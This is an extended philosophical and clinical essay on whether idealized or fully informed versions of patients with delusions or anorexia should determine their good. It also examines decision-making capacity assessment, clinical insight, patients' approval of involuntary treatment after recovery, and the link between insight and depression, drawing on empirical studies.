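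Psychiatrists have made serious mistakes in calling values pathological. In the nineteenth century, some psychiatrists in the American South diagnosed enslaved people who tried to escape with "drapetomania", a supposed disease whose main symptom was a desire for freedom. The Prindle Institute concludes that psychiatrists need a strong justification before calling a value pathological. Nora's case differs because her value may kill her, but then the justification for the label is the danger, which she says she accepts.

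*A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports a related complaint, that assessors sometimes presume incapacity from the diagnosis alone. In one survey of psychiatrists, *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72% agreed that treatment refusal comes from the anorexia and does not fully reflect the patient's true wishes or personality. But in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, Takimoto (2022) gave a case description to 223 physicians who treat eating disorders, and only 23% in Japan, 32% in the United Kingdom and 35% in the United States believed that patients with anorexia lack the capacity to make appropriate decisions. Physicians who saw impaired capacity put more weight on pathological values, though the survey can't show whether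 that emphasis led to their judgment or helped them justify it.

Evans's *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values* discusses paternalism, in which doctors override a patient's autonomy for what they take to be the patient's benefit. Many patients with anorexia endorse their symptoms, which fit their considered goals. Evans compares them to a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion because he believes accepting it would bar him from the afterlife. In both cases, the patient may be a legally competent adult, and doctors who imposed treatment would be acting against the patient's deeply held commitments about what is worth living and dying for.

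The Witness's refusal, however, rests on a claim about the afterlife that is either true or false, so full information might settle it. In this respect he is like Ruth and unlike Nora, who would refuse to gain weight whatever the facts about the afterlife were.

Some writers think doctors can avoid paternalism by building patients' own values into the aims of treatment. This has worked in other cases. Diane, an artist with bipolar disorder, stopped taking lithium because it dulled her experience of color. Her psychiatrist agreed that she could stay off it if a friend would prompt her to get short-term medication when she started to become manic. But Diane and her psychiatrist both wanted to control her mania, and only had to find a way to do so that left her able to paint.

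Evans argues that the same approach fails for anorexia. If Nora's doctors include her wish to stay dangerously thin among the aims of treatment, they violate their professional ethics. If they include only her other values, they have again decided for her which values count. Evans concludes that including patients' values can't remove the paternalism, but doesn't say whether anyone should respect anorexic values. The conclusion seems right, and it applies to idealization as well. An advisor who considers Nora's love for her sister but ignores her love of thinness has already decided which of her values count.

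### When one desire rules the others

Gough tries to explain what has gone wrong in such patients without judging what they value. Many philosophers hold that a desire undermines autonomy when it is not really the person's own, and they have proposed different tests for this. In one interpretation of Harry Frankfurt's view, a desire is the person's own only if they want to have it. Jonathan Pugh requires that acting on the desire be consistent with the person's other preferences and beliefs. John Christman asks whether the person would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how it arose.

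Nora's desire to be thin could pass all these tests. She wants to have this desire, it fits with the rest of what she wants, and she isn't alienated from its history. Many patients freely decided to lose weight before they became ill, so the disorder can't have caused the desire at that point. But Gough thinks the desire later got out of control. It became fixed, and patients revised any attitudes that conflicted with it. Their attitudes then fit together because one dominated the rest, a problem Gough calls "tyrannical coherence".

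Gough's solution is to add a condition that people decide autonomously only if they can resist the influence of any given emotion or desire on the decision. This condition concerns how people decide, so an assessor would not need an opinion about thinness. It also explains why Nora's consistency is not very reassuring.

But the condition may also apply to people we admire. A father who could not leave his child in a burning house can't resist his love for the child, yet few people would say he isn't deciding for himself. Ruth may be just as unable to resist her devotion. An assessor who exempts the father from the condition but not Nora may be relying on the fact that saving a child is good and starving is bad, and Gough wants to avoid relying on that.

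The condition also doesn't settle what is good for Nora. An idealized Nora who could resist her desire to be thin might start eating, but she might also consider her options calmly and remain thin. If she is not autonomous, the law may let other people decide for her, but they will still need some idea of what is good for her.

### Why improve wants at all?

These diagnoses all look for something in Nora to correct. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks the prior question of why anyone who thinks that people's wants determine their good should correct those wants at all. If wants detect an independent good, as his comparison with a watch requires, Nora may be like a watch that runs perfectly but is set an hour slow. Inspecting its parts won't reveal the error, but comparing it with another clock will. Subjectivists, who hold that a person's good depends on the person's own attitudes, deny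 that there is an independent good to compare Nora's wants with.

According to Sobel, Enoch considers several further defenses of appealing to informed wants rather than actual ones. One is that informed wants give more plausible answers. Enoch replies that many theories could be made to give plausible answers, so this one needs a further reason in its favor. Another defense is that people already look for more information when they are unsure what is good for them. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume there is an independent good to discover. But he concedes that subjectivists may escape his argument if they openly propose to revise our ordinary ideas about value. Sobel points out that many prominent subjectivists do propose this.

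Sobel's own defense is that a desire based on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing as it is. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they would be miserable together. She wants the marriage she imagines, which she can't have. Similarly, Martin wants a poisoner punished, but the man who would stand trial is innocent.

Sobel mentions a second defense that fits Martin's case better. If the purpose of reason is to find out what is true, then wants formed in light of the facts are as rational as wants can be. This defense applies to every false belief behind a want, not only beliefs about what an option would be like, so it covers Martin's reason for moving house. Sobel sets it aside because he thinks it is further from what subjectivists have had in mind, but it seems the stronger of the two for delusions.

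Accurate information might change what Nora wants. If she expects to feel satisfied once she is thin enough, but her ideal will keep shifting as she loses weight, she will never get the satisfaction she imagines. She might also like life at a healthy weight if she tried it. Sobel thinks a good can suit people who don't yet want it, just as butter pecan ice cream suits someone who would love it but has never tasted it. But if Nora correctly foresees that she will never be satisfied and would come to enjoy eating, and she still prefers to be thin, Sobel's defense gives no reason to discount her preference, because she wants thinness as it really is.

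Enoch was not persuaded. He begins his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, by observing that philosophers who base values on our responses rarely count all of our actual responses. They privilege some, and Enoch had already asked other subjectivists what justifies this. The question applies to Sobel too. Even if informed wants are more truly for their objects, why should that give them authority over a person who has other wants?

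Martin wants to be safe from poison, so he has his own reason to prefer wants based on the truth about his water. Nora may welcome accurate information about her body, but it's possible that nothing she cares about gives her a reason to accept a procedure designed to stop her valuing thinness. Sobel seems to have justified correcting her understanding of her options, but that justification doesn't cover changing what she prefers once her understanding is correct.

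Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have overlooked the different roles idealization can play. He argues that subjectivism requires idealization, but a different kind than most subjectivists propose. In *Subjectivism without Desire* (2012), he had argued that the attitude that matters is a person's judgment about what is good for them, not a desire. One way to combine these ideas is to use idealization to clarify what a person already values, without replacing it with what an improved person would value. Clearer thinking would then matter because people's judgments about their own good are often confused or incomplete.

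Clarifying people's values would help Shauna, who no longer knows what she cares about. An idealization that helped her find out would not impose anything on her. Clarification would also distinguish Martin's judgment that safety is good for him from his mistaken idea of how to get it. But if Nora judges, clearly and on reflection, that being thin is the best thing for her, clarifying her values would only confirm that judgment.

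### How much an idealization can add

A theorist who wants a different result for Nora has to add something more. The table compares some possible additions.

| What the theorist adds | Effect on Martin | Effect on Nora | What justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True beliefs | He stops believing in the poison | None, since she has them already | Accuracy |
| A clear view of her own values | He sees that he wants safety | May confirm that thinness comes first | Knowing what one values |
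| Enough food to think clearly | None | May weaken the value | Starvation can impair anyone's judgment |
| Power to resist any one emotion | His fear has less control over him | She could eat but might not | A standard of self-control |
| No pathological values | None, if his values are ordinary | Removes the value | A standard of mental health |
| Survival ranked above thinness | None | Removes the value | A view of what is worth living for |

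The additions near the top of the table are thin, meaning that people with very different values could accept them, and they may leave Nora's desire unchanged. Those at the bottom are thick enough to guarantee a change, but only because the theorist brings in a standard that Nora rejects. A subjectivist can't easily defend such a standard, since subjectivism was supposed to make Nora's good depend on her own attitudes.

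Good nutrition is the most promising condition to add between these extremes. One participant in the study of personal values was confused about what she valued, and the researchers suggest that starvation may have contributed. Hunger might distort anyone's thinking about any subject, so a theorist need not assume that thinness is bad to ask what Nora would want if she were well nourished. But becoming well nourished would change her body in the way she most wants to avoid, and she might object that the procedure was biased from the start. It also might not work, because a well-nourished Nora could still want to be thin.

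According to *On the limits of idealized values*, one purpose of idealizing is to allow for mistakes about what one should value. If such mistakes were impossible, whatever Nora now wants would be what she should value. But a thin idealization allows only for mistakes that its procedure can detect, and if Nora is coherent, she has made none of those.

A subjectivist could follow Street and accept that starving is good for a fully coherent Nora. This would not mean that her doctors should let her starve, because they may have reasons that do not depend on her good, such as the effect of her death on her sister. The alternative is that survival is good for people whether or not they value it. This view gives the answer most people want about Nora, but it also counts against the choices of the Jehovah's Witness and of anyone who knowingly risks death for a cause.

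Nora's own values from before she became ill might provide a standard that does not come from a stranger. They would not favor treatment in every respect, because she may have chosen to diet long before anyone thought she was ill. But she presumably was not willing to die in order to diet.

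## How psychiatry tests insight and decision-making capacity

When a patient refuses treatment, doctors can question only the actual patient, not Martin-Plus or Nora-Plus, and they have to decide whether to respect the refusal. The law mainly relies on decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, appreciate and reason about a particular decision and to express a choice. Psychiatrists also assess insight, a clinical concept rather than a legal one, which is closely linked to capacity in people with delusions.

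### Three dimensions of insight

The usual model of insight, which dates from 1990, has three partly independent dimensions: awareness of being ill, relabeling strange experiences as symptoms, and accepting treatment. One common interview, the Expanded Schedule for the Assessment of Insight, combines them into a score out of 28.

A person can have some of these without the others. Martin might agree that he is ill with anxiety but insist that the poisoning is real and has made him anxious. He would then be aware of an illness without relabeling his main symptom. Or he might take tablets to please his daughter while denying that anything is wrong with him.

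Chen and Gao estimate that about 50–80% of people with schizophrenia have impaired insight. They distinguish this clinical insight from *cognitive insight*, the capacity to question and correct one's own beliefs. A 15-item questionnaire scores cognitive insight as people's willingness to reflect on their own judgment minus their certainty about it. The two kinds of insight are only modestly correlated. In one group of patients followed for a year, cognitive insight declined while clinical insight improved.

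If a theorist replaced Martin's false beliefs, Martin would gain clinical insight at once. Exposing him to evidence would depend on something closer to cognitive insight. The follow-up results suggest that some patients come to see themselves as ill without getting better at doubting their own judgment. They may have accepted a doctor's view, or their symptoms may have faded.

### The four abilities

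Researchers most often assess capacity with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), a partly structured interview. The assessor tells the patient in simple terms about the diagnosis, the recommended treatment, the alternatives, and the risks and benefits of each. The assessor then rates four abilities. *Understanding* means being able to explain this information in one's own words, and *appreciation* means accepting that it applies to oneself. *Reasoning* means comparing the options and working out their consequences. *Expressing a choice* means settling on an option and saying so.

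Appreciation is the hardest to rate, because patients may reasonably disagree with their doctors. Under the tool's guidelines, disagreement counts against a patient if it rests on a delusion or another serious distortion of reality and has no reasonable basis in the patient's culture or religion. It also counts if the patient cannot give a comprehensible reason for it.

The MacCAT-T has no pass mark, so many assessors combine it with an ordinary clinical interview to reach a yes-or-no judgment. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make the specific decision, and an unwise choice alone is not enough to establish this.

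### Martin refuses a drug and an operation

Suppose Martin's doctors diagnose a psychotic disorder and recommend an antipsychotic drug. He repeats the information accurately and refuses the drug. The same week, a surgeon recommends repairing his hernia, and he refuses that too.

| Ability | Antipsychotic drug | Hernia operation |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | He can explain what the drug is for and its side effects | He can explain the operation and the risk of waiting |
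| Appreciation | He says he isn't ill and that the neighbor has misled the doctors | He accepts that he has a hernia and that surgery could repair it |
| Reasoning | A tablet can't take poison out of water, and it might make him too drowsy to keep watch | The hernia hardly bothers him, and he dreads a general anesthetic |
| Expressing a choice | A clear no | A clear no |

An assessor would probably find that Martin lacks capacity to decide about the drug, because his delusion is his reason for rejecting the diagnosis. He has capacity to decide about the operation, even if the surgeon thinks he is being foolish. He has the same delusion in both interviews, so capacity has to be judged separately for each decision.

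Martin's reasons matter more than the type of treatment. If he refused the operation because he thought the neighbor had bribed the anesthetist, he would fail on appreciation there too. He could have capacity to refuse the drug if he accepted that it might help him but had found its side effects unbearable when he took it before.

*Insight Under Scrutiny in the Court of Protection* (Gurbai, Fitton and Martin, 2020) surveys judgments of the court that settles disputes about capacity in England and Wales. One concerned JB, a woman with paranoid schizophrenia who did not believe she had a mental illness, and whose doctors were considering amputating her leg. In 2014 the judge held that someone without insight into their schizophrenia may still be able to decide about surgery, and that JB could.

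In a 2017 case, an expert concluded that SL, who had the same diagnosis, lacked capacity in several areas. She would not accept that she had neglected herself and lost weight, which had probably contributed to her ulcers. The expert thought she could remember this information but could not use or weigh it, because her illness stopped her from accepting it. Both women lacked insight into their schizophrenia, but SL also rejected facts that the expert considered relevant to her decisions.

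### How many patients lack capacity

Owen, David and colleagues (2009), in *Mental capacity, diagnosis and insight in psychiatric in-patients*, assessed 200 people soon after their admission to a London psychiatric hospital. They judged that 115 (58%) lacked capacity to decide about their main treatment. The rate varied greatly with diagnosis. Among patients in a manic episode, 22 of 23 lacked capacity, compared with 31 of 39 with schizophrenia, 15 of 46 with depression and 1 of 15 with a personality disorder. Another 150 admitted patients did not take part. They were more likely to refuse treatment, so the true rate may have been higher.

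Other studies have found lower rates. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* (Calcedo-Barba, Fructuoso and colleagues, 2020) describes one review in which the median rate of incapacity among psychiatric in-patients was 29%. In another, the median was 45% in psychiatric settings and 34% in medical ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among those who lacked capacity, medical patients mostly had trouble with reasoning, while psychiatric patients more often had trouble appreciating their problem and the need for treatment.

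Much of the variation in reported rates of incapacity comes from the threshold researchers use. *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients* (Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues, 2024) cites two analyses of the same 215 Irish in-patients. By a strict cut-off on the MacCAT-T, 1.9% were totally incapable of consenting to treatment, but 34.9% lacked capacity under Irish legal criteria. The paper concludes from 20 studies that more than half of psychiatric in-patients can decide about their treatment or admission.

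Capacity also changes over time. In one study they review, the share of patients without capacity fell from 24% at admission to 5% at follow-up. People living at home also do better than those on a ward. Vincens Pons, Salvador-Carulla and colleagues (2020) report in *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* that more than 70% of out-patients with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder understood their treatment options. But understanding is only one of the four abilities, and Martin has it.

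### How closely capacity follows insight

In the London study, patients with capacity had an average insight score of 23 out of 28, and those without it averaged 10. If we picked one patient with capacity and one without at random from those with psychotic disorders, the one with capacity would have the higher insight score about 92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 99% for bipolar disorder and 86% for non-psychotic disorders, mainly depression.

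This link may be weaker than it appears, because the same researcher interviewed each patient about both insight and capacity, and an impression formed in one assessment could have influenced the other. But the gap is very large, and other studies have found that poor insight predicts incapacity.

Insight is a much less useful guide to capacity outside psychosis and bipolar disorder. Patients with non-psychotic disorders who had capacity all scored above 18 for insight, but so did many who lacked capacity. Owen and colleagues describe a woman with depression who earned full marks for insight by attributing her low mood to a mind and body that were ill. But she experienced the illness as guilt and punishment, so treating it made no sense to her. She accepted the correct statement that she was ill but meant something quite different by it. A theorist who gave her only true statements might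 also miss this error.

Among patients with psychotic disorders, those without capacity had much more severe delusions than those with it, by about 1.5 standard deviations. Hallucinations hardly differed between the groups. Presumably a patient who hears a voice can still decide well about treatment, as long as the voice does not change what the patient believes about being ill. Scores on a test of abstract reasoning did not reliably separate the groups either, which fits the case of Martin, whose logic is fine.

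### What helps and what gets in the way

Calcedo-Barba and colleagues also summarize a review of 23 studies, with 1,823 participants, on what helps and hinders capacity in psychosis. Patients with more severe symptoms had less capacity, with correlations of −0.45 for understanding, −0.31 for reasoning and −0.23 for appreciation. Severity therefore accounted for about 20% of the variation in understanding but only 5% in appreciation. Part of the reason may be that someone with few symptoms can still fail on appreciation because of a single delusion.

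Education, verbal ability and the ability to monitor one's own thinking were associated with better understanding. Simpler information and metacognitive training seemed to improve capacity. The only trial of this training had 19 patients and no control group. Understanding and reasoning improved, but appreciation did not clearly improve. Shared decision-making helped in one trial but not in another.

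Real patients often decide better when they have less to think about, and extra information can make it harder for them to choose. In one study that Marcó-García and colleagues cite, about 25% of patients could not choose between two drugs and no treatment, and this rose to 37.5% when they received more information. Full-information theories avoid this problem by assuming that the idealized person can also handle every fact, as Railton does with A+.

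### Capacity compared with idealization

If Martin has capacity to refuse the hernia operation, his doctors must respect his refusal, even if Martin-Plus would want him to have it. If he lacks capacity to refuse the antipsychotic, he might still refuse it when fully informed, even knowing the truth about the water, because the drug would make him gain weight. A finding of incapacity means only that someone else has to decide for him.

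Capacity is also a threshold, so a patient who understands enough to decide can make a valid choice while ignorant of much else. In a full-information theory, by contrast, any missing fact could change what is good for the person. The difference makes sense because capacity protects people from interference, and hardly anyone could refuse treatment if they had to be fully informed first.

By law, assessors are supposed to judge how people decide and leave the content of their decisions to them. The appreciation requirement makes this difficult. Martin understands and reasons as well as many patients whose refusals doctors respect, but he fails on appreciation because of what he believes. Many of his answers would be sensible if the neighbor really were poisoning him, so the assessor has to judge whether the water is clean.

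For *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, Sjöstrand, Karlsson and colleagues (2015) interviewed eight Swedish psychiatrists. The psychiatrists typically treated capacity as a matter of both being able to understand one's condition and need for treatment and holding certain beliefs about them.

This resembles the stipulation that Martin-Plus knows the water is clean, but it checks far fewer beliefs. Because of the exemption for culture and religion, a Jehovah's Witness can have capacity to refuse a blood transfusion, although full information might change his mind. The tool's questions about appreciation also concern only the illness and its treatment. Suppose Ruth needs an operation and accepts everything the surgeon tells her, but refuses it because recovering would take her away from her mission for a month. She might score well on appreciation even though her refusal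 depends on a delusion. Ruth-Plus would know that the mission isn't real and would probably want Ruth to have the operation.

An assessor in England could argue that the delusion prevents Ruth from weighing what she has heard. That may well be right, but the assessor would then be judging her goals as well as her understanding of the medical facts. Nora's case is even harder, because the assessor could not point to any false belief behind her goal.

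### Does "lack of insight" just mean disagreement?

Critics have long complained that doctors and tribunals use "lack of insight" to discount patients who disagree with them. Kate Diesfeld, who has studied mental health tribunals in New Zealand and Australia, objects that insight can affect whether patients remain in the hospital against their will, even though it is ill-defined and the law does not mention it.

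The survey of Court of Protection judgments supports part of this complaint. Gurbai and colleagues found that insight in the clinical sense played a role in 53 of the 412 judgments published between 2007 and 2018. None of the 53 defined it or relied on a scale. They used it variously to mean accepting that one had a mental health problem, understanding the problem, recognizing risks, recognizing one's need for care, or seeing the value of treatment. One judgment used "capacity" and "insight" interchangeably. Others reported a lack of insight alongside a lack of capacity without explaining how the two were connected.

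These findings show that the term is vague, but not that it simply means disagreement. Some of the disputes were about facts that anyone could check. One woman insisted her road sense was excellent, while a psychiatrist concluded that she had no insight into how unsafe she was near traffic. Watching her cross a road would show who was right. It is much harder to establish whether a patient has failed to see the value of a treatment or has simply judged it differently.

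In October 2018, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidance to health services in England, advised that insight and capacity are distinct, and that practitioners who think insight is relevant should record what they mean by it and how it affects the person's capacity. Gurbai and colleagues found no case that fully met this standard, although nearly all the judgments predated it.

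The Swedish interviews are better evidence that some doctors equate capacity with agreement. The psychiatrists typically assumed that psychiatric patients who refused treatment lacked capacity, but considered medical patients who refused it unwise but capable. One said that a capable person is either not mentally ill or has no indispensable need for care. When asked directly, though, the psychiatrists usually agreed that someone with a serious disorder can have capacity. Swedish law may encourage the confusion, because it allows doctors to treat some patients with serious psychiatric disorders against their will without showing that the patients lack capacity. Sjöstrand and colleagues conducted only eight interviews, so they can't say how common these attitudes are.

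Assessors usually agree with one another. In the five studies in Marcó-García and colleagues' review that reported chance-corrected agreement, it was at least 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But assessors would also agree if they all mistook refusal for incapacity, so high agreement doesn't refute the criticism that they make this mistake.

Capacity assessments may also be biased. In the London study, 34 of 40 Black African patients lacked capacity, compared with 45 of 106 white patients. Differences in diagnosis, substance misuse and self-harm explained part of the gap. The remaining gap was substantial but no longer statistically significant. Owen and colleagues could not tell whether it reflected a real difference, factors they had not fully accounted for, or bias in the interview or the test.

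Owen and colleagues' results are some evidence against the charge of circularity. If assessors judged patients to have capacity simply because they accepted treatment, the treatment part of the insight score should predict capacity best. In psychosis and bipolar disorder, it did slightly worse than the parts about awareness and relabeling, though the differences could have been due to chance. Owen and colleagues also found that the relabeling questions alone predicted capacity about as well as the whole scale. But this evidence is limited, because relabeling requires patients to agree that certain experiences are symptoms, and the interviewer has already decided that they are.

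A stronger defense is that an illness can make a person unaware of being ill. The legal scholar Ken Kress argues that someone without insight lacks knowledge essential to an autonomous decision about treatment. This seems to be true of Martin, who refuses the antipsychotic because he thinks his doctors are treating the wrong problem, not because he weighs the drug's benefits differently. Sjöstrand and colleagues add that presuming seriously ill patients lack capacity may be a useful rule of thumb, but that it will sometimes be unfair to a patient who has capacity.

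If the criticism is wrong, assessors should question a patient who agrees with the doctor for a bad reason as carefully as one who refuses. Suppose Martin accepts the antipsychotic because he thinks it is an antidote to the poison. Under the MacCAT-T's guidelines, he fails on appreciation just as he did when he refused. In practice, a doctor relieved to hear him say yes may never ask why. One of the Swedish psychiatrists considered asking for medication despite delusions a kind of capacity in itself.

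## What people endorse after recovery, and what losing a delusion costs

Suppose the antipsychotic works and, a few weeks later, Martin knows that his water is clean and remembers how sure he was that it was poisoned. He is now the closest real person to Martin-Plus, though he is still far from fully informed and may be tired, sedated or ashamed. If someone asks him whether his doctors were right to overrule him, he faces much the same question as Railton's advisor.

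### A month after admission

Owen and colleagues asked real patients a question of this kind. Of the 115 people in their London study who had lacked capacity on admission, they interviewed 94 after a month, or at discharge if that came sooner. Ten others refused, and eleven had left before they could be interviewed. The interviewer reassessed each patient's capacity before asking whether doctors had made the right decisions on the patient's behalf.

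Thirty-five patients had regained capacity, and 29 of them (83%) said yes. Because the sample is so small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 66% to 93%. Of the 59 who still lacked capacity, 49 were able to answer, and 20 of those (41%) said yes.

Of the patients who regained capacity, 21 had entered the hospital under the Mental Health Act, which allows doctors in England and Wales to treat some people against their will. They approved about as often as the other 14, although only a large difference would show up in groups this small. Nineteen of the 21 agreed that doctors had decided for them when they needed it. Only 4 of the 20 who answered felt they had been able to decide for themselves at the time, compared with 21 of 31 detained patients who still lacked capacity.

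These answers suggest that an informed Martin would probably side with his doctors. They don't show that patients were grateful, since a patient may approve of an admission and still have hated it. Four of the detained patients who had regained capacity wished that doctors had not made some of the decisions. But 34 of the 35 accepted that doctors should be able to decide for some people with mental health problems, though ten of them had reservations.

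### Why approval rates differ

Other studies have found less approval. McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe (2016), in *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, analyzed data on 2,030 involuntary patients in ten European countries. Three months after admission, researchers asked the patients to rate their admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). Of the 1,353 who answered, 847 (62.6%) gave a rating above 5. Kane and colleagues reported in 1983 that, among American patients whose doctors considered them much improved, 69% thought two months later that it was fortunate the hospital had detained them. In a large British study by Priebe and colleagues, 40% of patients thought a year later that their involuntary admission had been justified.

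| Study | Who answered | When | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Patients who had regained capacity | About 1 month | 83% |
| London | Patients who still lacked capacity | About 1 month | 41% |
| United States | Patients much improved, in their doctors' opinion | 2 months | 69% |
| Ten European countries | Involuntary patients, with or without capacity | 3 months | 63% |
| Britain | Involuntary patients, with or without capacity | 1 year | 40% |

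Much of the variation probably depends on who answered. Across the two London groups, 49 of 84 patients (58%) approved, which is close to the European figure. The questions also differed. Martin might agree that he needed the drug but think he could have taken it at home, and so approve of the treatment but not the admission. And the European researchers counted a neutral rating of 5 as disapproval. The British figure is harder to explain because nobody recorded how many of those patients had capacity when they answered. Some may have relapsed, and others may have felt freer to complain after leaving the hospital.

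The way doctors carry out a decision also seems to matter. Among European patients, 57.7% of those medicated by force approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the rest. Force here meant physical restraint, or strong psychological pressure from at least three members of staff. The difference remained after McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted for diagnosis, initial symptoms and country, whereas seclusion and restraint had no clear effect on approval. A recovered Martin could think, without contradiction, that he needed the drug and that nobody should have held him down to inject it. Martin-Plus might have wanted the doctors to spend another week persuading him.

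Missing patients make all these figures uncertain. A third of the European patients gave no answer, so the approval rate could be anywhere from 42%, if none of them approved, to 75%, if all of them did. Even before that, only about half the patients at each center were eligible, and about half of those agreed to take part. Many of the patients admitted in London also never joined that study. People who refuse to talk to researchers in a psychiatric hospital may well have a lower opinion of the hospital than those who agree.

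Patients may also say what they think their doctors want to hear, especially if they hope to go home sooner. Owen and colleagues told patients that the interviews would not affect their care, but some may not have believed this. Pride could have had the opposite effect, since someone who has argued with the staff for a month may not want to admit that the staff were right.

### The thank you theory

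The psychiatrist Alan Stone called one common justification for involuntary treatment the "thank you theory". It holds that doctors may override a refusal only if the patient lacks capacity and the treatment is likely to help, since the patient would then presumably thank them after regaining capacity. This resembles a full-information theory, with the patient's future self in place of an imaginary one.

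The theory may be circular. A patient's later opinion is supposed to have authority because the patient has recovered, but doctors recognize recovery partly by the patient's agreement with them. If Martin still insists after a month that he was never ill, he will probably fail the appreciation test again and be found to lack capacity. His complaint would then lower the 41% approval rate among patients who hadn't regained capacity, but not the 83% rate among those who had. Assessing capacity first, as Owen and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem, because the capacity interview already covers what patients think of their illness and treatment.

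But agreement is not simply part of the definition of regaining capacity. Six of the 35 patients who regained capacity did not say that the right decisions had been made for them, and 20 patients who had not regained capacity did say so. A patient can also accept a diagnosis and still think the doctors chose the wrong drug.

Treatment could also produce approval by changing what patients value. If a drug had no effect on delusions but made everyone who took it grateful, patients' thanks wouldn't be evidence that it had helped them. Sidgwick made a similar point about people who come to prefer the lesser good and never regret it. Martin's approval raises this worry less, because he has changed his mind about a fact that anyone can check by testing the water. If Nora gains weight in the hospital and is then glad that her doctors fed her, her approval may depend on caring less about thinness,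 which is the change she refused. Wishes she had recorded before she became ill wouldn't have this problem.

The studies also lack a comparison group of similar patients whose refusals doctors respected. Some of those patients might have recovered anyway and been just as glad that doctors left them alone, since people often come to accept what happened to them.

Later thanks also can't justify treating someone who never recovers. After a month, 63% of the London patients whom Owen and colleagues saw again still lacked capacity. Some presumably regained it later, but others may not have, and we can't assume that those others would have agreed with the patients who recovered. Treatment had so far given the patients who still lacked capacity side effects without restoring it, so even a fully informed patient might have had reason to refuse. Only 29 of the 94 patients (31%) had both regained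 capacity and approved, so a doctor deciding on the night of admission can't count on the patient's approval within a month.

### When insight hurts

A patient who approves of the treatment may still be unhappy with what it reveals. Patients with better insight into their illness tend to have milder psychosis and function better, but they also tend to be more depressed and less satisfied with their lives. Psychiatrists call this the *insight paradox*.

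Belvederi Murri (2015), in *Is good insight associated with depression among patients with schizophrenia?*, combined 59 studies and found a correlation of 0.14 between insight and depression. This link is weak, as insight accounts for about 2% of the variation in depression between patients. A patient with above-average insight would have about a 54% chance of above-average depression, compared with 50% if there were no link.

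The correlation with depression was 0.17 for attributing symptoms to an illness, which is what Martin does when he decides that the poison was a delusion. Accepting the need for treatment had no clear link with depression. In another meta-analysis, *The insight paradox in schizophrenia* (2020), patients with better insight had a lower quality of life, but awareness of being ill was the only part of insight with a statistically significant link. So depression and lower quality of life seem to come with knowing that one is ill, and not with wanting treatment.

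Correlations can't show that insight causes the distress. Depressed people may remember bad events, including their illness, more readily and so score higher on insight. Lopez-Morinigo and David (2024), in *Is too much insight bad for you?*, call for clinical trials to settle which causes which. Without such trials, the best evidence comes from following patients over time.

*Modeling the Longitudinal Effects of Insight on Depression, Quality of Life* (Ehrminger, Urbach and colleagues, 2019) measured insight in 738 patients in France with stable schizophrenia or related disorders, who were invited back a year later. Half did not return, though they had differed little from those who did, and the final analysis covered 344 patients. Those with better insight at the start were more likely to decline in quality of life and to become more depressed and suicidal. Suicidality at the start did not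 predict changes in insight, which suggests that insight comes first. Ehrminger and colleagues propose that insight lowers quality of life, which deepens depression, which increases suicidality. But they took only two measurements, a year apart, so they could not observe these steps occurring in that order.

*Changes in insight and outcome over the early course of first-episode psychosis* (Lopez-Morinigo, Diaz-Caneja and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful picture. The trial included 443 people in their first episode of psychosis who started taking the antipsychotic amisulpride. Clinicians rated each patient's insight on a seven-point scale, and the average rose from 4.4 to 5.1 in four weeks. Insight improved in 54% of the patients who could be compared, stayed the same in 34% and worsened in 12%.

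At the start of the trial, patients with better insight were slightly more depressed and suicidal and had a lower sense of well-being. Four weeks later, these correlations had disappeared. Patients whose insight had improved were more likely to be in remission and no more likely to be depressed. But patients who had started with better insight were still more depressed at four weeks when Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues adjusted for severity of illness.

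The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, patients with better insight at the start tended to have worse mood later, but only the trial tested whether gaining insight did harm. Ehrminger and colleagues mention an earlier study with the same pattern, in which patients with better insight at the start became more suicidal over two years, while those whose insight improved became less so. One plausible explanation is that insight hurts most when symptoms don't ease. A woman who still hears voices may be distressed to know she is psychotic without feeling any better, whereas in the trial, insight usually improved as the psychosis receded.

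That explanation would also limit what the trial can prove. Everyone in it took the drug, so relief from psychosis may have hidden the distress of learning about it. Four weeks is also short, since Martin might feel better within a month and only later take in what he did to his neighbor. The trial probably missed people with very poor insight too, because patients had to agree to take part.

Insight is linked less strongly to suicide than to depression. Chen and Gao describe a systematic review in which the link between insight and suicide was weak and inconsistent, and depression accounted for most of it. *Insight and risk of suicidal behaviour in two first-episode psychosis cohorts* followed 181 patients for ten years and 112 for five. Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues report that it did not establish a direct link between developing insight and a higher risk of suicidal behavior. The French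 results suggest that it isn't absurd to worry that Ruth-Plus might rather not exist than be Ruth, but the evidence as a whole gives no reason to think that this reaction is typical.

### What the bad news contains

What patients conclude from learning that they are ill also matters. Chen and Gao report that hopelessness and low self-esteem help explain why patients with more insight tend to be more depressed. This link is much stronger in patients with more internalized stigma, meaning they apply society's contempt for mental illness to themselves. If Martin thinks that people with psychosis are dangerous and worthless, accepting his diagnosis means accepting that he is too.

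Hardman, Gleeson and colleagues (2023), in *The role of insight, social rank, mindfulness and self‐compassion in depression*, studied 145 young people in Melbourne who were in remission after a first episode of psychosis. They found no significant link between insight and depression. Those who felt inferior were more depressed, but this did not hold for those who were not harsh on themselves. The study excluded people at high risk of suicide, so it may have missed some of those whom insight hurt most. Still, it suggests people can know they have been psychotic without being devastated by it.

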